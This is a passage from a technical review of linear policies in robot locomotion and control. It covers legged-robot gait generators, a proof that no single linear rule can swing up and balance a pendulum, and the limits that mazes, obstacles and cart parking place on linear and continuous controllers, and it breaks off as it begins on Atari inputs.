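| Iscen and colleagues | Minitaur | 7 | 11 | 77 | flat | yes |
| Paigwar and colleagues | Stoch 2 | 11 | 20 | 220 | slopes to 11° | no |
| Rahme and colleagues | low-cost quadruped | 12 | 14 | 168 | bumps | yes |
| *Learning Linear Policies for Robust Bipedal Locomotion on Terrains with Varying Slopes* | Digit | 8 | 10 | 80 | slopes to 20° | preliminary |
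| Krishna and colleagues | Digit | 12 | 5 | 13 | slopes to 11°, steps to 8 cm | yes |
| Mhaske and colleagues, with contacts | simulated quadruped | 16 | 14 | 224 | bumps, 8° slope | no |

### How much feedback steady walking needs

If a gait generator produces most of a robot's motion, the robot might be able to walk without the linear policy. Raffin and colleagues used oscillators this way on a real quadruped with springs between its motors and legs. The oscillators, set by fewer than 25 numbers, produced the fastest walking gait recorded for that robot.

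Much of the performance depends on the timing of the joint movements. When Raffin and colleagues removed the delays between joints, the simulated swimmer's return fell from 356 to −82. When they used a single frequency for the whole cycle instead of a separate one for each half, the one-legged hopper's return fell from 1,241 to 986.

To test the effect of a faulty sensor, Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor. This quickly lowered the returns of SAC, the strongest deep method in their comparison, but did not affect the oscillators, which don't use sensors. A network trained with the noise performed much better with it, which suggests that the sensor had not been necessary. Random pushes did worsen the oscillators' performance, and Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that a policy without feedback cannot recover from a fall.

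Steady walking on flat, familiar ground can therefore need very little feedback if the robot's body and gait suit each other. Minitaur's walking generator kept the robot upright for a while without feedback, but its bounding generator failed immediately. Feedback matters more when the ground, the commanded speed or the forces on the robot change, and the linear policies in this section respond to those changes.

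### Reading the whole controller

The thirteen coefficients are easy to read, but they are only part of Digit's controller. To predict a joint movement, a reader also needs the equation of the foot's path, the inverse kinematics, the rules that keep the torso upright and the swinging foot parallel to the ground, and the settings of the joint motors. On these robots, most of the nonlinear computation comes after the linear policy, whereas in a deep network it comes before the linear last layer. The coefficient count doesn't include this computation, but engineers wrote each part of it for a known purpose, which makes it easier to understand than a network's hidden layers.

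The generator also changes what a coefficient means, because the same coefficient can move a leg in opposite directions at different points in the step cycle. In Minitaur's generator, the forward swing of a leg is a centre position plus *a* × cos(*t*), where *t* follows the step cycle and the policy sets the stride, *a*. If the policy increases *a* when the robot tilts, the leg reaches further forward in one half of the cycle and further back in the other.

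Minitaur's policy receives the sine and cosine of the phase φ, so it can add its own rhythm to the gait. For example, a correction of 0.3 × sin φ + 0.4 × cos φ is a wave with an amplitude of 0.5 radians, which may strengthen or cancel the generator's wave. A reader who looks only at the generator could therefore misjudge the gait.

The coefficients on Stoch 2's three successive readings of each angle need similar care to interpret. Suppose the coefficients on the current and previous tilt are 5 and −4. Because 5 × current − 4 × previous equals current + 4 × (current − previous), the policy responds weakly to the tilt and more strongly to its change since the last step, though the coefficients look like two large, opposing effects. Paigwar and colleagues found this history of readings essential for walking robustly.

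As with the simulated hopper, reading the controller does not show whether the robot will stay up, so Krishna and colleagues tested this. They pushed Digit while it walked and plotted each joint's angle against its speed. The curves returned to the same repeating loop.

### Where these designs stop

Digit's stair policy gets no information about the steps ahead. It lifts the foot high, and if the foot hits a step, one of the 13 coefficients converts the sudden loss of speed into a higher foot path. This worked on steps up to 15 cm high in simulation and 8 cm on the real robot. Slopes, stairs and commanded walking each have their own table of coefficients, so somebody has to choose the right one.

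Gaps are a harder problem because none of these policies has an input that describes the ground ahead. The slope estimate comes from where the feet have already been. A robot about to step into a hole has the same inputs as one about to step onto solid ground, so a linear policy takes the same action in both cases whatever its coefficients are, and so would a deep network with these inputs.

Getting up after a fall is difficult for a different reason. The generator produces a repeating foot path, and standing up does not follow one. In simulation, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a linear policy that could get up without a generator, so the difficulty comes at least partly from the generator.

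Deep policies now handle much of this. *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026) reviews work in which legged and humanoid robots cross stairs, stepping stones and obstacles that demand agility. In *LIPM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Perceptive Locomotion in Bipedal Robots* (2025), a biped with a depth camera walks outdoors over grass, gravel, slopes and stairs. When dense grass interfered with the camera, the robot stepped on the edge of a stair but kept going. When it slipped on fallen leaves, it stopped following the commanded speed until it regained its balance. A single linear policy weighs speed errors against tilt in the same way at every moment, so it cannot change their relative importance after a slip.

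Some researchers have kept the generator and replaced the linear policy with a neural network. *Efficient Learning of Locomotion Skills* (2022) uses a deep network to correct the foot positions and adjust each leg's frequency separately. In *Learning-based Hierarchical Control* (2024), one network produces the basic rhythm and another modifies it, which lets a quadruped handle stairs and jump over an obstacle as high as itself.

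Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, build each joint's movement from three sine waves, whose shapes a reader can plot for any commanded speed. A small network then adjusts the movement, but it can change the size of each wave by at most 30% and shift the centre of a joint's swing by at most 0.15 radians. A reader who doesn't understand the network can therefore still know how far the shape of the commanded movement can depart from the plot. The timing can change much more, because the network can move the gait forwards or backwards by up to a hundredth of a cycle every 4 milliseconds. On a real Unitree Go2 quadruped, the controller reached a provisional top speed of 3.67 metres per second.

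Jia and colleagues also trained a version that sets the joint targets directly, without the sine waves. After training with varied physics, both versions closely followed commands of 1 and 2 metres per second in simulation. At a command of 4 metres per second, the direct version reached 3.78 and the sine-wave version 3.28, and neither fell in eight trials. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so another training run might change the gap.

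## Pendulum swing-up: why one linear rule fails

A fallen robot has to get up and then stay up. A pendulum with a weak motor at its pivot presents a much simpler version of this task, and a few lines of algebra show that no linear policy can both swing the pendulum up and keep it upright.

In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, the policy receives cos θ, sin θ and the angular speed ω, where θ is the angle from upright. It outputs a torque between −2 and 2. An episode starts at a random angle, with a speed between −1 and 1, and lasts 200 steps. Each step costs θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001 × torque², so the best possible return is zero, and a pendulum that hangs straight down throughout scores about −1,974. A copy of the environment by Google (2020) contains the equation of motion, for a rod of mass 1 and length 1, gravity of 10 and steps of 0.05 seconds. With these numbers it becomes

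θ″ = 15 sin θ + U

where U is three times the torque and so lies between −6 and 6. The motor can hold the rod against gravity only where 15 sin θ is below 6, which means within about 24 degrees of straight up or straight down. To climb higher, the pendulum has to build up energy by swinging, like the car in Mountain Car. The car's episode ends at the flag, but the pendulum also has to stop at the top and stay there.

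A linear policy for this task has the form

U = a cos θ + b sin θ + cω + d

with the result clipped to ±6. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) states that no linear controller can both swing up and balance a pole on a cart. For the pendulum, the stability test from the balancing task and a count of energy are enough to prove it. The proof below is elementary and does not come from a published paper.

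### Staying up needs a negative speed coefficient

For the pendulum to rest exactly upright, U has to be zero there, so a + d = 0. Close to upright, the closed loop is then

θ″ = (15 + b)θ + cω

which is stable only if b is below −15 and c is below zero, so that the speed term acts like friction. The condition on c is the same if the policy holds the pendulum at a slight tilt.

### Getting up needs a positive one

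The pendulum's energy is

E = ½ω² + 15 cos θ

which is −15 when it hangs at rest and +15 when it stands upright at rest. The climb therefore takes 30 units. As in Mountain Car, only the motor changes the energy, here at the rate U × ω.

Suppose c is zero or negative. Let G(θ) be the policy's push at angle θ when the pendulum is still. The speed term makes the push at most G(θ) when ω is positive and at least G(θ) when ω is negative. In both cases the motor adds no more energy than G(θ) alone would.

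G(θ) depends only on the angle, so any energy it adds as the pendulum swings out, it removes as the pendulum swings back through the same angles. The net energy added therefore depends only on the starting and current angles, not on the number of swings. The rod turns through π radians from the bottom to the top, and G(θ) never exceeds 6, so the motor can supply at most 6π, or about 18.8 units. Reaching the top takes 30 units, so the pendulum never gets there.

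The pendulum stays far below the top. At φ radians from the bottom, the motor has supplied at most 6φ, and the climb has used 15(1 − cos φ). The two are equal at 0.85 radians, or 49 degrees, and beyond that the climb needs more than the motor can have supplied, all the way to the top. The pendulum therefore gets no further than a single steady push would take it. It stays at least 131 degrees from upright, so its return for the episode is about −1,050 at best.

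A positive c adds energy on every swing and can carry the pendulum over the top, but it also makes it impossible to stop at the top.

The linear policy fails because it multiplies the speed by one fixed coefficient, which would have to be positive at the bottom and negative at the top. The proof does not require the policy to be linear in cos θ and sin θ, so replacing a cos θ + b sin θ with a deep network that takes only the angle would not help if the speed term stayed the same.

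### When the proof applies

The proof assumes continuous time, a start from rest at the bottom and no outside disturbances. The simulator moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, which adds errors, but they are small compared with the motor's shortfall of 11 units out of 30. The result also holds if clipping is replaced by any function that always rises with its input and levels off at ±6, such as a scaled version of the tanh used in many small networks.

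The proof holds only if the motor is weak enough. The comparison of 6π with 30 stops working once the limit on U exceeds 30/π, or about 9.5 (a torque of 3.2). Checking the positions in between, as in the 49-degree calculation, extends the proof to a limit of 10.9 (a torque of 3.6). Beyond that, one steady push can lift the pendulum all the way, so the proof no longer rules out a linear policy. With a limit above 15, the motor can overcome gravity at every angle.

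The starting position matters too. A pendulum that starts high on one side can swing down through the bottom and up the other side while the motor pushes in the same direction, so it covers more than half a circle and can gain enough energy to reach the top. The same energy calculation rules this out for any start within 54 degrees of the bottom, even at the highest starting speed Gymnasium allows. Those angles make up 30% of the random starts, so a linear policy that can hold the pendulum upright fails to raise it in at least three episodes out of ten.

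### What linear policies and small networks score

The random-guessing experiment by Oller and colleagues included this pendulum and Acrobot, a task in which a motor swings a two-part pendulum. The table shows the best average return among 10,000 randomly drawn policies of each kind. The networks have four units in each hidden layer, and the score needed to count a task as solved comes from public leaderboards.

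| Task | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −812 | −870 | −635 | −140 |
| Pendulum, with constant terms | −828 | −797 | −814 | −140 |
| Acrobot | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 | −60 |
| Acrobot, with constant terms | −72.8 | −73.8 | −73.8 | −60 |

No policy came close to a return of −140 on Pendulum. The larger network's lead over the linear policy disappeared when the policies had constant terms, so the experiment is weak evidence that hidden layers help. It also gives a poor estimate of the best linear return, because few random draws can balance the pendulum. In this set-up, a linear policy can do so only if its weight on sin θ is below −2.5 and its weight on speed is negative. About 30 of 10,000 draws of standard normal weights meet both conditions, and most of those also have a weight on cos θ that tilts the pendulum or pushes it over.

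On Acrobot, the linear policies did as well as the networks. MOSAIC's *Classic Control* describes the goal as swinging the double pendulum above a bar and doesn't mention balancing it there. If balancing isn't required, the policy only has to add energy, as in Mountain Car, and one sign for each speed coefficient may be enough. All of the linear policies pass the success threshold of −100 that Kohler and colleagues set for Acrobot, but none would pass a threshold of −60.

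Kohler and colleagues use a threshold of −400 for Pendulum. Small networks tended to get higher returns than linear policies or trees across their eight classic control tasks, which include both pendulums. Given the proof, one would expect the same on Pendulum, but a result for the whole group can't confirm it for one task.

### Two rules and a switch

Control engineers solved the swing-up long before deep reinforcement learning. Åström and Furuta (1996), in *Swinging up a Pendulum by Energy Control*, proposed controlling the pendulum's energy instead of its position. Once the energy equals that of the upright pendulum, the pendulum swings to the top without further control, and a separate rule can balance it there.

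In their version the motor moves the pivot sideways. For a motor that turns the rod directly, the same idea gives

U = k × ω × (15 − E)

clipped to ±6. When the pendulum has too little energy, this rule pushes in the direction of motion, and when it has too much, the rule brakes. At exact rest it does nothing, so the pendulum needs a slight nudge to start.

With a large k, the motor runs at full power until the energy is nearly right. The pendulum first swings to 49 degrees from the bottom, then to 122 degrees on the other side, where it has 8 units of energy and needs 7 more. The motor adds 6 units per radian, so it supplies those 7 in the first 67 degrees of the third swing. It then switches off, and the pendulum coasts to the top.

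The energy rule can't keep it there. Near upright both ω and 15 − E are almost zero, so the motor barely reacts to a small tilt, and the pendulum falls and swings round again. A balancing rule has to take over, for example

U = −24 sin θ − 6ω

which gives two roots of −3 near the top. The change from one rule to the other can be very gentle. A pendulum with the right energy approaches the top at a speed of about 3.9 times its remaining angle, so the two terms almost cancel. If the switch happens at 0.2 radians, the balancing rule uses less than 3% of the motor's range.

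Speed matters as much as angle at this point. If the pendulum passes the top at more than 1.56 radians per second, gravity's torque exceeds the motor's before the motor can stop the rod, and no policy can prevent the fall on the other side. *A new swing up law for the Furuta pendulum*, about a pendulum on a rotating arm, describes the usual practice as waiting until the pendulum is both near upright and slow enough.

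Åström and Furuta also calculated how many swings their moving-pivot pendulum needs. One swing is enough if the pivot can accelerate at 4/3 of gravity. Two swings require 0.58 of gravity, five require 0.24 and ten require 0.13. They compared energy control with the fastest possible strategy, which gives the pendulum too much energy and removes the excess just before it reaches the top. With a pivot that can accelerate at five times gravity, the excess is more than 200%, so a small error in the model can spoil the arrival. They recommend an excess of 10–20% instead. Even that would be difficult on the Gymnasium pendulum. A 10% excess is 3 units of energy, and the motor can absorb only 1.2 after the top, so it would have to start braking before the top.

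The energy rule is not linear in the measurements, but two linear rules can also swing the pendulum up and balance it if the first is weak enough. Suppose the motor applies U = 0.035ω until the pendulum comes within 0.3 radians of upright, and then the balancing rule takes over. Each swing adds at most about 1.1 units of energy, so the pendulum can't arrive with more energy than the motor can absorb. But from a start 6 degrees from the bottom, this takes nearly three minutes, and a Gymnasium episode lasts 10 seconds.

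The cart-pole version also uses one rule to swing the pole up and another to balance it. *RLOC* (2019) notes that a single LQR policy solves the swing-up effectively only from states near upright. *Comparison of Reinforcement Learning algorithms applied to the Cart Pole problem* (2018) switches from a swing-up rule to LQR when the pole is within 12 degrees of upright. Its LQR rule has four coefficients: −1.00, −1.78, −26.31 and −3.84.

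The four coefficients almost certainly apply to cart position, cart speed, pole angle and angular speed, in that order. The paper lists angle and angular speed first, but in its equations gravity acts through the third state variable, and gravity's effect depends on the pole's angle. The printed order would put the coefficient of −26.31 on the cart's position, making it look as if the policy hardly reacts to the pole's tilt.

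In these designs, engineers wrote both rules and chose where to switch between them. Wabartha and Pineau instead used training to find the linear pieces for cart-pole swing-up.

### One product instead of a switch

The energy rule has a single coefficient, k, and is linear in one computed feature, the speed multiplied by the energy shortfall. It pushes the pendulum in the direction it is moving, less hard as the energy approaches its target, and brakes if the energy goes past it. Someone who knows what energy is can understand this rule more quickly than most tables of coefficients.

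The feature does much of the work, though. Written in terms of the original inputs, the rule is

U = 15kω − 15kω cos θ − 0.5kω³

and someone who saw only the numbers 15, −15 and −0.5 might not recognise an energy formula. The rule also gives up the property that a change in one measurement always has the same effect. For a slow pendulum, one extra unit of speed raises the push by 30k at the bottom and by almost nothing near the top. And whoever computes the feature has to know the strength of gravity and the length of the rod, or the rule will aim for the wrong energy.

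A simpler feature is enough to get around the proof. Multiplying the speed by cos θ gives a quantity that changes sign between the bottom and the top, which is what the fixed speed coefficient could not do. Consider the policy

U = −24 sin θ − 6ω cos θ

Near upright, cos θ is close to 1, and the rule matches the earlier balancing rule. Near the bottom, cos θ is close to −1, so the speed term becomes +6ω and adds energy. The sine term pushes the rod towards upright from either side.

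According to the equation of motion, a pendulum nudged slightly from the bottom, with U clipped at ±6, first swings about 46 degrees, then about 83 degrees to the other side. On the third swing it reaches the top and settles there. This calculation covers only one starting position in continuous time, so the policy would still need testing from other starts and in the stepped simulator. But it shows that a task no linear policy can solve may need only one multiplication and two coefficients, with no switch or hidden layers.

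### Letting training choose the features

A designer who doesn't know which product to add can include many of them. A polynomial policy of degree 2 is linear in the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products. For the pendulum's three inputs, it has ten terms including the constant, and the policy above uses two of them. The ten coefficients would be ambiguous, like those on the humanoid's overlapping inputs, because cos² θ + sin² θ is always 1.

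A sparse polynomial policy deals with some of this by removing terms. Each coefficient has a learned on–off mask, and training subtracts a penalty for every term that stays on, so a term survives only if it raises the return enough to outweigh its penalty. *HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) compares such a policy with its own method, in which one network generates the weights of another. The paper tests the policy on two tasks other than the pendulum: calming a chaotic wave with eight sensors and eight actuators, and steering a particle through a swirling flow.

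They trained the polynomial policy with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with an ordinary network trained the same way:

| Average training return | Wave | Swirling flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse polynomial | −186 | −69 |
| Ordinary network | −208 | −77 |
| Best method with generated weights | −70 | −29 |

The polynomial's lead on the wave task could be chance, since the returns varied by 50 to 70 points across the five training runs. Its lead on the flow task is clearer. The polynomial is simpler than the methods with generated weights, but they did much better on both tasks.

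The number of terms also grows quickly. The wave policy has nine inputs, and the ninth is a physical parameter that sets the strength of an outside force. If the list includes every product, each actuator has 55 possible terms and the whole policy has 440, before the mask removes any. The ordinary network has about 70,000 adjustable numbers.

When Botteghi and colleagues gave the policies a wrong value for the physical parameter, the polynomial policy's return hardly changed, because its coefficients on that parameter were close to zero. The parameter therefore had almost no effect on the policy's actions, which protected the policy from errors in the value but also kept it from adapting when the force really changed.

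## Mazes and obstacles: tasks that need different rules in different places

A linear policy fails on the pendulum because one coefficient would have to be positive at the bottom and negative at the top. Mazes and obstacles cause a similar problem because the right action depends on where the agent is. Two geometric facts show which of these tasks a linear policy cannot solve.

The first is that a linear policy, before clipping, averages its actions halfway between two states x and y:

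K(x + y)/2 + b = ½(Kx + b) + ½(Ky + b)

With clipping, each component of the action at the halfway point still lies between its values at the two ends.

The second is about discrete actions. The states that receive one action form a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. To see why, suppose one action has the highest score at two states x and y. Its lead over any other action is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its lead at a point between x and y is a weighted average of its leads at x and y. Neither lead is negative, so the action has the highest score all along the line.

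"Between" refers to the policy's inputs, not to physical space. A designer who adds a computed feature changes which states lie between which.

### Four rooms, two directions

A building has two floors with two rooms each, and every room has one exit. On the ground floor the exits are in the outer walls, while on the upper floor both rooms open onto a staircase in the middle. A robot that knows its side of the building (x = 0 for left, 1 for right) and its floor (y = 0 for ground, 1 for upper) has to choose whether to go left or right to leave its room.

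A linear policy goes right when ax + by + c is positive and left when it is negative. Each room sets one condition:

| Room | Way out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ground floor, left | left | c < 0 |
| upper floor, right | left | a + b + c < 0 |
| ground floor, right | right | a + c > 0 |
| upper floor, left | right | b + c > 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + 2c < 0, and adding the last two gives a + b + 2c > 0. No coefficients satisfy both, so every linear policy leaves the robot facing a wall in at least one room. This pattern, in which opposite corners need the same action, is called exclusive-or. The convexity fact also shows that no linear policy works, because the building's two diagonals cross at its centre, so the centre would have to belong to both regions.

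There are several simple ways past this limit. With the product xy as an extra input, the rule "go right if x + y − 2xy − 0.5 is positive" works in all four rooms. A network with two hidden units can do the same. So can a policy that switches between two linear rules, one for each floor, and most people would find that version the easiest to read. A robot with memory can turn round when it hits a wall. Flipping a coin at every step also works, but the robot wastes many moves.

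### Left or right of an obstacle

In one example, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and chooses its sideways speed, between −1 (right) and 1 (left). Its target is on the midline, 3 units ahead. An obstacle blocks the way from 1 to 2 units ahead and extends 0.4 to either side of the midline. The vehicle and target come from *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022), but the obstacle's dimensions are invented for illustration.

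Suppose the designer wants the vehicle to pass the obstacle on the nearer side. A vehicle that starts 0.3 to the left of the midline should steer left at full speed (output 1), and one that starts 0.3 to the right should steer right at full speed (output −1). A linear rule that gives those two outputs gives 0 on the midline, so a vehicle that starts there drives straight into the obstacle. On the far side of the obstacle, a vehicle on the left has to steer right and one on the right has to steer left, so the four requirements together form the exclusive-or problem again.

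A linear policy can pass the obstacle if it always uses the same side. For example, it can set the sideways speed to 1.5 minus the distance travelled, clipped to the limits. A vehicle that starts on the midline is then 0.88 to the left when it reaches the obstacle and back on the midline when it reaches the target. A vehicle that starts 0.15 to either side of the midline also clears the obstacle and finishes 0.15 from the target. So the averaging fact rules out a linear policy here only if the policy must use both routes.

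Imitation can cause the same crash in a deep network. If human drivers in identical positions steer left (−1) half the time and right (1) half the time, the average squared error of a steering command u is ½(u − 1)² + ½(u + 1)² = u² + 1, which is lowest at u = 0, straight ahead. A bigger network does not fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) cites the objective's inability to represent several valid actions as a reason researchers moved to other objectives.

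### Small trees that solve mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a shallow decision tree can be an optimal policy for any maze of a certain kind. The tree is oblique, meaning it can split the maze along slanted lines.

A single linear rule may not give the shortest route even in a maze with one obstacle. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), and the obstacle fills the space between x = 2 and x = 4 and between y = −3 and y = 5. The robot moves one unit up, down, left or right at each step. From (4, y), on the obstacle's right-hand edge, the route below it takes y + 10 steps and the route above takes 14 − y, so the robot should go down if y is less than 2 and up if y is more than 2. An optimal policy goes up at (4, 3) and also at (0, −3), where the goal is straight above. It goes down at (4, 1)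 and at (0, 5). The line between the two "up" points crosses the line between the two "down" points at (3.2, 1.8). A linear policy would have to score "up" both higher and lower than "down" there, so no linear policy in x and y is optimal. A linear policy might still reach the goal by a longer route.

Mansour and colleagues extend the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and add lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, whose corners are the points where the lines cross. Their main step is to prove that some shortest path always goes first to a corner of the robot's current rectangle and then from corner to corner. This reduces the infinite maze to a finite one that a standard shortest-path algorithm can solve.

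The tree first finds the robot's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. Each of these tests uses only one coordinate. The tree then compares the rectangle's corners by the length of the shortest path from the robot to the goal through each one. Inside a rectangle, the robot's distance to each corner is linear in x and y. For example, the distance to the lower left corner increases with x + y and the distance to the upper right corner decreases, so the tree chooses between them by testing whether x + y is below some number.

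With k obstacles in d dimensions, the tree's depth is at most proportional to log k + 2^d. A two-dimensional maze with ten obstacles has up to 21 lines in each direction, and the robot needs about 13 questions to choose its first corner. After that it doesn't need to start again from the top of the tree, because each answer is an instruction such as "move left until x = 4".

The result depends on several assumptions. The obstacles are boxes aligned with the axes. The abstract places the maze in continuous space, but the robot's positions are whole-number grid points. Every move succeeds, or else fails with the same probability everywhere, which leaves the robot where it was and multiplies every route's cost by the same factor. The algorithm also needs the full map. The theorem therefore shows that a good tree exists and can be computed, but not that an agent could learn one by trial and error.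 (Wabartha and Pineau have trained policies with 8 to 64 linear pieces on mazes.)

Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call these trees interpretable because they are trees and not neural networks, without testing whether people can read them. The user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite favoured ordinary trees over both slanted trees and linear formulas.

The objection is fair, particularly for the tree as a whole. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth alone, but the tree for the ten-obstacle maze has to distinguish more than 400 rectangles. In ten dimensions, a single box can have 1,024 corners to compare. But each slanted question is simply whether one corner offers a shorter route than another. That may make these questions easier to follow than the slanted questions in a tree fitted to data, but nobody has tested this.

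### A limit that smooth networks share

A network with one hidden layer can handle the four rooms, so the limit applies only to linear policies. But no continuous rule, whether linear or a deep network, can steer round an obstacle from every starting point.

The earlier vehicle example shows why. If the vehicle starts 1.5 to the right of the midline, it can move at most 1 to the left before it reaches the obstacle, so it has to pass on the right. Likewise, if it starts 1.5 to the left, it has to pass on the left. Under a smooth rule, nearby starts lead to nearby paths, so as the starting point moves from one side to the other, the point where the vehicle reaches the obstacle gradually moves across too. Some starts in between therefore lead to a crash. A rule that changes more steeply near the midline narrows this band of starts but cannot remove it.

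The general result does not depend on a constant forward speed. If a continuous rule brings a robot stably to a goal, the starting points from which it succeeds must form a region without holes. The free space around an obstacle has a hole, so the rule must fail from some starting points. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, traces this result to a theorem by John Milnor and illustrates it with a dog that has to get round an obstacle to reach a cat. According to *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), the standard setting with round obstacles has at least one saddle point for each obstacle, where the robot can come to rest, although a slight displacement in most directions would carry it away.

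A rule that jumps at the midline lets the vehicle steer hard left on one side and hard right on the other, but De Priester and colleagues showed that it can fail with an imperfect sensor. They trained a network with DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method that chooses from a list of actions, in this case five sideways speeds. The network learned to pass the obstacle on the nearer side. With errors of up to 0.1 in the measured position, the vehicle still got past when it started 0.15 to either side of the midline, but it crashed when it started on the midline. The errors kept putting the measured position on the wrong side of the line, so the vehicle alternated between steering left and right and on average went straight ahead.

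De Priester and colleagues fixed this with one bit of memory. They split the course into two overlapping regions, trained a separate policy for each, and let the vehicle change policy only when it left its current region. Engineers call this delay in switching hysteresis. As long as the overlap is wider than the sensor's error, the error can't make the vehicle switch back and forth between policies. With the same sensor errors, the new controller reached the target from all five starts they tried, including the midline. Berkane and Bisoffi (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, also use hysteresis to switch between heading for the goal and avoiding obstacles, and they guarantee that the robot reaches the goal.

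Memory makes the policy slightly harder to read, because the position alone no longer determines the action. Randomness can also free a stuck robot, given enough time. A small random push moves the robot off a saddle point, and the rule then moves it farther away.

### Parking a cart

Some vehicles are difficult to park even in an empty space. A shopping cart with fixed back wheels can roll forwards or backwards and turn, but it can't slide sideways. If θ is its heading, u₁ its rolling speed and u₂ its turning rate, then

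forward motion = u₁ cos θ

sideways motion = u₁ sin θ

change of heading = u₂

where forward and sideways are measured from the direction in which the cart should end up facing. The cart can reach any position and heading by manoeuvring. But no continuous rule that depends only on its current position and heading can park it stably, meaning that the cart reaches the exact spot and heading from every nearby start and that small errors never grow into large ones.

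This follows from a condition that the control theorist Roger Brockett proved in 1983, as *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) explains. Suppose a continuous rule did park the cart. Around the parking spot there would be a region whose boundary the motion always crosses inwards. A slight constant drift, such as a side wind, would not change that, so by a fixed-point theorem the cart could stand still somewhere in the region. To do so, its own velocity would have to cancel the drift exactly. Since the drift could point in any direction, the cart would have to be able to produce every small velocity, including one directly sideways. But a purely sideways velocity requires u₁ cos θ = 0. When the cart faces roughly the right way, cos θ isn't zero, so u₁ must be, and the cart isn't moving sideways either.

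Sontag shows that the same reasoning covers any vehicle that stays still when its controls are at zero and has fewer independent controls than coordinates to correct. Allowing a small parking error doesn't help, because *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* extends the condition to target regions whose Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, is not zero. A solid ball has an Euler characteristic of 1, so the condition still applies when the vehicle only has to park within a few centimetres and degrees of the target. The extension doesn't cover a ring-shaped region, whose Euler characteristic is 0.

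Todorovski, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Robot Parking by Feedback*, review the ways round the condition. One is to use a rule that changes over time. Such rules can be smooth, but the cart tends to swing back and forth, and delays can upset the timing. Another is to switch between rules with hysteresis, which can make the cart zigzag.

Whether a sudden jump in the rule is enough depends on how the controller applies the rule. Todorovski and colleagues state that even a discontinuous rule can't stabilise the cart, while Sontag reports a proof that discontinuous rules can stabilise any system that suitable controls can bring to its target. The two statements use different definitions of motion under a discontinuous rule. In the first, a cart on the boundary between two actions can follow a blend of them, which brings back the averaging problem. In the second, a computer measures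 the state, holds one action for a short time and then measures again. Most robots work this way, but they have to measure often enough, especially near the target.

Nishimura, Tanaka and colleagues used randomness instead in *Stochastic Asymptotic Stabilizers for Deterministic Input-Affine Systems* (2011). They studied a simplified form of the cart's equations and measured progress with a function that falls to zero at the target. On one line of states, no action lowers this function at first. Random noise in the controls moves the system off the line, and the function slopes downwards on either side. The noise fades out at the target. The rule is continuous and brings the system to the target with probability one. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) describes a related change of aim, from bringing one vehicle to a point to bringing a probability distribution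 of positions to a target distribution.

The most surprising way round, for a reader of linear policies, is to change the inputs. Todorovski and colleagues describe the cart's state by its distance ρ from the spot, the angle γ through which it must turn to face the spot, and the direction δ of the spot, measured from the final heading. Smooth rules in these inputs can park the cart, and an early design was linear. One such rule is

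rolling speed = ρ

turning rate = 5γ + 4δ

For small angles, the distance ρ and the angles δ and γ follow ρ′ = −ρ, δ′ = γ and γ′ = −4γ − 4δ. The distance shrinks steadily, and the angles also decay to zero because both roots of their characteristic equation, s² + 4s + 4 = 0, are −2. A reader can therefore check this policy in the same way as the pole's, although no smooth network that receives x, y and θ can perform the same task.

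Brockett's condition does not apply to this rule because the rule is not continuous in the original coordinates. The direction δ jumps when the cart crosses the line directly in front of the spot, and it is undefined at the spot itself. A cart that already faces the right way but is one centimetre to the side of the spot has γ and δ both at 90 degrees, so it turns sharply away from that heading, and it would turn just as sharply if it were one millimetre to the side.

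## Atari games: why the choice of inputs decides the result

In the tasks so far, the policy received a short list of physical quantities such as angles and speeds, but a video game player has only the screen. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into a standard test for learning agents. Each screen has 160 × 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the reward is usually the change in the game's score.

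A linear policy on the raw screen would need at least 33,600 coefficients for each action. The bigger problem is that each coefficient applies to a single pixel. When a ball moves, it lights up different pixels with their own coefficients, so what the policy learns about a ball in one corner doesn't carry over to a ball in another.

### A ball, a paddle and six pixels

In a tiny example game, the screen has two rows of three pixels. The ball lights one pixel in the top row and the paddle lights one in the bottom row. The player moves the paddle one column left, one column right or not at all, and then the ball drops. A catch scores 1 and a miss scores 0. Walls stop the paddle at the edges.

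No weighted sum of these pixels can detect whether the ball is above the paddle. If the ball and paddle are each in column 1 or 2, they line up only when both are in column 1 or both are in column 2, which is the exclusive-or pattern of the four rooms. For the same reason, in a shooting game such as Space Invaders, a linear policy that reads pixels and can only fire or wait can't fire whenever an alien is overhead and wait otherwise.

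Choosing a direction is easier. With coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 on the top row and 1, 0 and −1 on the bottom row, the sum is the ball's column minus the paddle's column. The policy can then move right when the sum is above 0.5, move left when it is below −0.5 and otherwise stay put. It catches the ball on seven of the nine possible screens, and on the other two the ball is out of reach. But the method fails with more objects, because their contributions can cancel out. Balls in columns 1 and 3 give the same sum as no ball, so a paddle in the middle would stay there and miss both.

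### From predicted scores to a policy

The early Atari agents did not search for a policy directly, as Mania and colleagues did for simulated robots. They learned a value function, which predicts how much the agent will go on to score after each possible action. A linear value function has the form

Q(s, a) = θₐ · φ(s)

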